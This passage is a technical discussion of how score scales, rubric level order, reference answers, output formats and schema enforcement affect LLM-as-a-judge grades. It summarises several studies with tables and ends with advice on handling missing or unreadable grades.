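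People assigned Llama 2's strength labels, so its results don't show that a judge model's labels would work as well. If a judge model used "much better" too often, pairs that people consider close would get large margins, and the reward model would learn to exaggerate those differences. Checking how often people agree with each label would reveal this problem before training.

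## How score scales and output formats change grades

A judge that grades one answer at a time has no strength labels, so it has to express its whole assessment as a number. For a judge model, 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100 are often different grades, though most people assume they are the same and choose the scale by habit. The format in which the judge has to return the number can also change the grade.

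### 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) had six judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. Everyone could use decimals on every scale, so the experiment tests the effect of the scale's range, not the number of levels.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which resembles Pearson's correlation but also falls when one side's scores are consistently higher or more spread out than the other's. The table compares the judges' average score with the people's.

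| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

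The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about how the choice of scale affects reliability, and this ranking is not very certain either. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 25 items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.75. Comparing scales on the same items is more precise, but a gap of 0.05 on one benchmark could easily be due to chance. Temperature mattered as much as scale. On the 0–100 scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people was 0.704 at temperature 0.7 and 0.784 at temperature 1, a bigger difference than any between scales in the top row.

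The prompts may have favoured 0–5, too. The printed prompts for SummEval, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench include an instruction to score from 0 to 5, then end with a line giving the range being tested. The researchers say they filled in their templates for each scale, but if the 0–5 instruction stayed in any of them, judges using the other two scales received contradictory instructions.

Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the 0–10 scale's weakness. The AI judges agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others. But agreement among the six men on the human panel fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women barely changed.

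A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the task matters far more than the scale. The task also affects how consistently a judge scores the same items on different scales. The judges' average agreement with themselves across the three scales was 0.958 on moral choices but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, so part of that inconsistency is random.

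### Ranges with awkward ends

A study from November 2026 tried 13 scales, including some that nobody would choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on each scale, with no level descriptions, and converted every score $s$ to a number out of 100:

$$100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Of the converted scores, 14.2% differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this is rounding. Whole numbers on the −5 to 2 scale are 14.3 points apart after conversion. A judge using whole numbers would round a grade of 91 out of 100 to 5 on the 0–5 scale, which converts to 100, but to 1 on the −5 to 2 scale, which converts to 85.7. The researchers don't compare these shifts with repeat runs on the same scale, so ordinary inconsistency accounts for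 an unknown share.

Averages differed even between ordinary scales. On Arena-Hard's questions, GPT-5-mini's average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. On a set of writing tasks, its averages on the same three scales were 89.9, 84.5 and 85.9, respectively. A four-point difference between two published averages may therefore mean only that the studies used different scales.

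Scores shifted most with two narrow ranges. The table shows GPT-5-mini's most common score on each of several scales, and how many of its scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–100 scale.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of scores | Converted to 0–100 | Moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 77.9% | 100 | 16.0% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 53.1% | 100 | 12.1% |
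| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 | 81.5% |

On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the judge apparently used 7.0 as its score for excellent answers, and the conversion turned those scores into 80s. It seems to use certain familiar numbers instead of the actual top of the scale. This doesn't explain every result, since 4.6 is no rounder than 4.7 and the judge readily reached 2.04.

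Telling the judge what deserves the highest and lowest scores removed most of the large differences between scales on maths questions. When the prompt reserved the maximum for a fully correct answer and the minimum for a completely wrong one, the share of MATH-500 scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. Listing the permitted scores lowered the share only to 25.4%. On Arena-Hard's open-ended questions, stating what earns the maximum had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because "fully correct" is less clearly defined for such questions.

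Judges also differed greatly in how much the scale changed their scores. Switching from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than 10 points, and 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's. But when eight models were graded on six of the scales, they ranked in the same order every time, on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. The choice of scale therefore matters mainly to someone who sets a pass mark.

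### The order and names of the levels

A rubric usually describes its levels from 1 up to 5. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried listing them from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replacing the digits with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. The best level still has the highest label on its scale (5, A or v), unlike in experiments that renumber the levels.

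Between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores changed, depending on the edit and the dataset, and up to 46% of Qwen3-8B's did. Most changed by one level. The judges ran at temperature 0, so most of these changes probably aren't random. The next table shows whether the changes helped, as measured by rank correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench.

| Judge | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
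|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Mistral Small | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |

Putting the best level first helped all five judges here, though only by 0.016 on average, and helped three of the five on a second dataset with human scores. Letters and Roman numerals had no consistent effect. The researchers recommend "intentional yet meaningful deviation from convention", but differences this small are weak support for that advice. They also say that random order tends to harm every judge, yet GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose under random order on both datasets. Listing the levels from best to worst takes no extra work and is worth trying, but I doubt it would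 improve a poor judge much.

Li, Dou and colleagues noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the prompt of a judge for a financial assistant shifted its scores for unrelated answers. In the experiments that followed, a reference answer labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4 pulled several judges' scores towards that number. A reference answer labelled 5 didn't distort scores in this way, and it gave some of the best agreement with people. A prompt with room for only one reference answer should therefore use one that deserves full marks.

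### Ties and false precision

A finer scale should produce fewer ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this by having judges score RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 and from 1 to 99, without written reasons. They reduced each score distribution to a single score in several ways, including the most likely score, the median, a pessimistic score that leaves out only the lowest 1% of the probability, and the mean rounded to a whole number. The table shows how often the two answers in a pair tied.

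| Score used | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
| Median | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Pessimistic | 16% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often with 99 levels. They tied less often (9% against 13%) when it wrote an explanation first, so using 99 levels doesn't always increase ties. The increase probably occurs because judges favour multiples of 5. On MT-Bench, with explanations and 99 levels, GPT-4o gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring score 0.002. A user who sees only the written score therefore gets mostly 75s, 80s and 85s, although the scale appears to distinguish 82 from 83.

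*The Format is the Filter* (2026) found the same thing with three other judges. The judges used 66% to 100% of the capacity of yes-or-no and five-level scales, but only 7% to 10% of the capacity of a 100-point scale, roughly the capacity of a scale with seven to ten levels.

A finer scale produces fewer ties, but not necessarily better grades. With 99 levels, the accuracy of GPT-4o's rounded mean on RewardBench rose from 85.2% to 86.5%, because the finer scale broke ties in pairs that always have a right answer. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes disagreed about the winner, the rounded mean's squared error rose from 0.146 to 0.182, because the finer scale produced a fully confident verdict in pairs that were close to even. The unrounded mean rarely ties, and using 99 levels lowered its RewardBench accuracy by 1.3 points for GPT-4o and left it unchanged for Llama.

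A long scale adds little when users can see the judge's probability for each score. Users who can't see these probabilities mostly get round numbers, so their grades are coarser than the scale suggests. Averaging several samples on a short scale is a less misleading way to get decimals.

### From the judge's text to a stored grade

The output format can also change a grade. A model's rating from 1 to 5 can conflict with its own true-or-false verdict, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined the internals of open models to find out why. Different grading tasks relied on a shared set of internal components, and separate, more fragile components then converted the judgment into the requested format. If other models work the same way, some of the disagreement between formats comes from this conversion rather than from a change in the judgment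 itself.

Builders use three layers of control to get a grade that a program can store:

1. The prompt requests a format, such as a last line reading "SCORE: 4" or a JSON object, which is a set of named fields in curly brackets.
2. The software enforces a schema, a formal description of the permitted output. Before the model picks each token, the software rules out every token that would break the schema. If the score must be a whole number from 1 to 5, only those five digits remain available at that point.
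3. A parser reads the grade from the text and checks that it is in range. If it can't, a retry rule decides whether to ask again and what to record if the second attempt also fails.

Just asking a judge for JSON works better than it used to. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* found that most models included the requested JSON in their output, but few returned only JSON, and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that at least 99.99% of one judge's 486,620 grading outputs were valid JSON.

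The parser can still make mistakes. If a judge writes "Score: 8/10" and the program takes the last number in the text, it records a 10. Enforcing a schema prevents that kind of error, but then the judge can't say that the answer is missing or decline to grade it unless the schema has an option for those cases.

### Whether enforcement makes the grade worse

Experiments on the effects of output format have had mixed results, and most of them tested reasoning problems instead of grading. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured output made most open models less accurate in reasoning and writing, whether or not the format was enforced, while recent closed models seemed to avoid the problem. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found a similar divide within one company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format, but Haiku, a smaller Claude model, scored 80.7% with a detailed prose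 prompt and 52.5% when the same information came as instructions for JSON. Every output could be parsed, so parsing failures can't explain the drop.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it separately. Requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

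On the other side, *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that enforcement consistently improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format matched the schema. Its argument is that enforcement then rules out only invalid outputs, which would have been useless anyway. The condition matters, as an invented example shows. A schema permits only PASS or FAIL, but the prompt doesn't mention this, and the judge would complete its reply in one of these ways:

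| Reply | Probability without enforcement |
|---|---|
| PARTLY MET | 0.25 |
| PASS | 0.05 |
| FAIL | 0.20 |
| A sentence beginning with another letter | 0.50 |

FAIL is four times as likely as PASS, the only other valid reply. But suppose the first token is a single letter. The software must allow both P (0.30) and F (0.20), and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises P to 0.6. Once the judge has written P, it can only complete PASS. Enforcing the format therefore makes a judge that favoured FAIL pass the answer 60% of the time, or every time at temperature 0. If the prompt had named the two verdicts, the judge would have been unlikely to start writing "PARTLY MET".

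Such a mismatch could explain some of the losses, but not those that appeared without enforcement, which probably arise because the model has to reason and fill in fields at the same time. Both *The Format Tax* and *Constrained Decoding* report that models can do worse when they reason inside a structured format than when they reason freely. In *The Format Tax*, letting the model reason first, in a reasoning mode or a separate call, recovers most of the lost accuracy. Putting a reasons field before the score field is a weaker version of this, because the judge still has to reason inside the JSON.

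*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared prompts for judges grading records of AI agents using software tools. When Qwen3-32B judged a Llama model, a prompt that asked for JSON with a separate entry for each metric beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a different judge and a different model to grade, the JSON prompt did better by 3.9 points on easy items and 2.4 on medium ones, but worse by 0.8 on hard ones. Listing the metrics separately may have helped more than the JSON syntax did. Because the study compared prompts, it doesn't isolate the effect of enforcing the JSON format.

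With a large current model, I would enforce the schema and name the permitted values in the prompt. With a small open judge, I would first grade a sample with and without the enforced schema, because of the 25-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B. The failure to look for is what *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls "wrong answer, valid schema", which no parser can detect.

### What happened in a large run

Han and Kim enforced a schema and allowed one retry, and only 27 of their 129,770 requests (0.021%) still produced unreadable output. The highest rate for any combination of judge and rubric was 0.105%. The whole run took just under 24 hours and cost about $237.

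The grading went well because most problems came up in a test beforehand. Each judge first had to grade 30 invented items, half clearly good and half clearly bad, in every output format. A judge failed if it scored a bad item above its good counterpart or if any of its outputs was still unreadable after a retry.

A Gemini model failed this check on the more complicated format, so the researchers replaced it with a newer one, which also failed. They then wrote prompts that asked for output contradicting the schema, so that outputs would match the schema only if the service enforced it. With their original setting, all 20 outputs matched when they sent requests one at a time, but none of 20 matched through the cheaper batch service. A different setting worked in both. The fault was therefore in the service, not in either model. A builder who checked only the simple score-only format would have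 missed it, because that format passed throughout, with the model following the prompt without enforcement.

The second problem was the output limit. They had allowed 64 tokens for a bare score, which is plenty for a digit. But Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before answering, and its reasoning used up the limit in 9 of 90 pilot outputs, so they raised the limit to 512. *Inference for Reasoning Models* had the same problem when a limit on thinking gave Qwen an implausible score of 0.272. If accuracy drops suddenly after a reasoning mode is turned on, it is therefore worth checking the token counts before blaming the reasoning.

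### Dropped and defaulted grades

Programs differ in how they handle a grade that is still missing after the retry. Han and Kim recorded it as missing. Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced unreadable scores with the minimum score of 1 and counted unreadable comparisons as ties. Other programs leave the answer out, often without notifying the user.

Both dropping and defaulting can bias an average. If a share $m$ of the grades is missing, the readable ones average $s_r$, and the missing ones would have averaged $s_m$, then

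- dropping the missing grades changes the average by $m(s_r - s_m)$
- replacing them with a default $d$ changes it by $m(d - s_m)$.

Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from system A on a scale from 1 to 10. It returns 90 readable scores with an average of 8, and runs out of tokens on the other 10. System B has no missing scores and an average of 7.8.

| Average for system A | If the missing answers deserved 4 | If the missing answers deserved 9 |
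|---|---|---|
| With all 100 grades | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Missing grades dropped | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Missing grades counted as 1 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In the first case, dropping A's missing grades puts it ahead even though it is worse. In the second, A is better, but counting its missing grades as 1 puts it behind. Neither rule is safe, because grades don't go missing at random. A judge is most likely to hit the limit on answers that need a lot of checking, which may be unusually bad or unusually thorough.

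Han and Kim had 27 missing outputs, a rate at which missing grades can move an average on a five-point scale by less than a thousandth of a point. At the 10% rate in their pilot, missing grades could have moved the average by up to 0.4 points.

The program should store the raw output and count the failures separately for each system. Repeating the same request at temperature 0 will usually fail in the same way, so the retry should change whatever caused the failure, for instance by raising the token limit. If some grades are still missing, the builder can calculate the average twice, first with every missing grade set to the minimum and then with every one set to the maximum. For system A, that gives 7.3 and 8.2. System B's average of 7.8 lies between them, so the two systems can't be ranked until someone supplies the ten missing grades.
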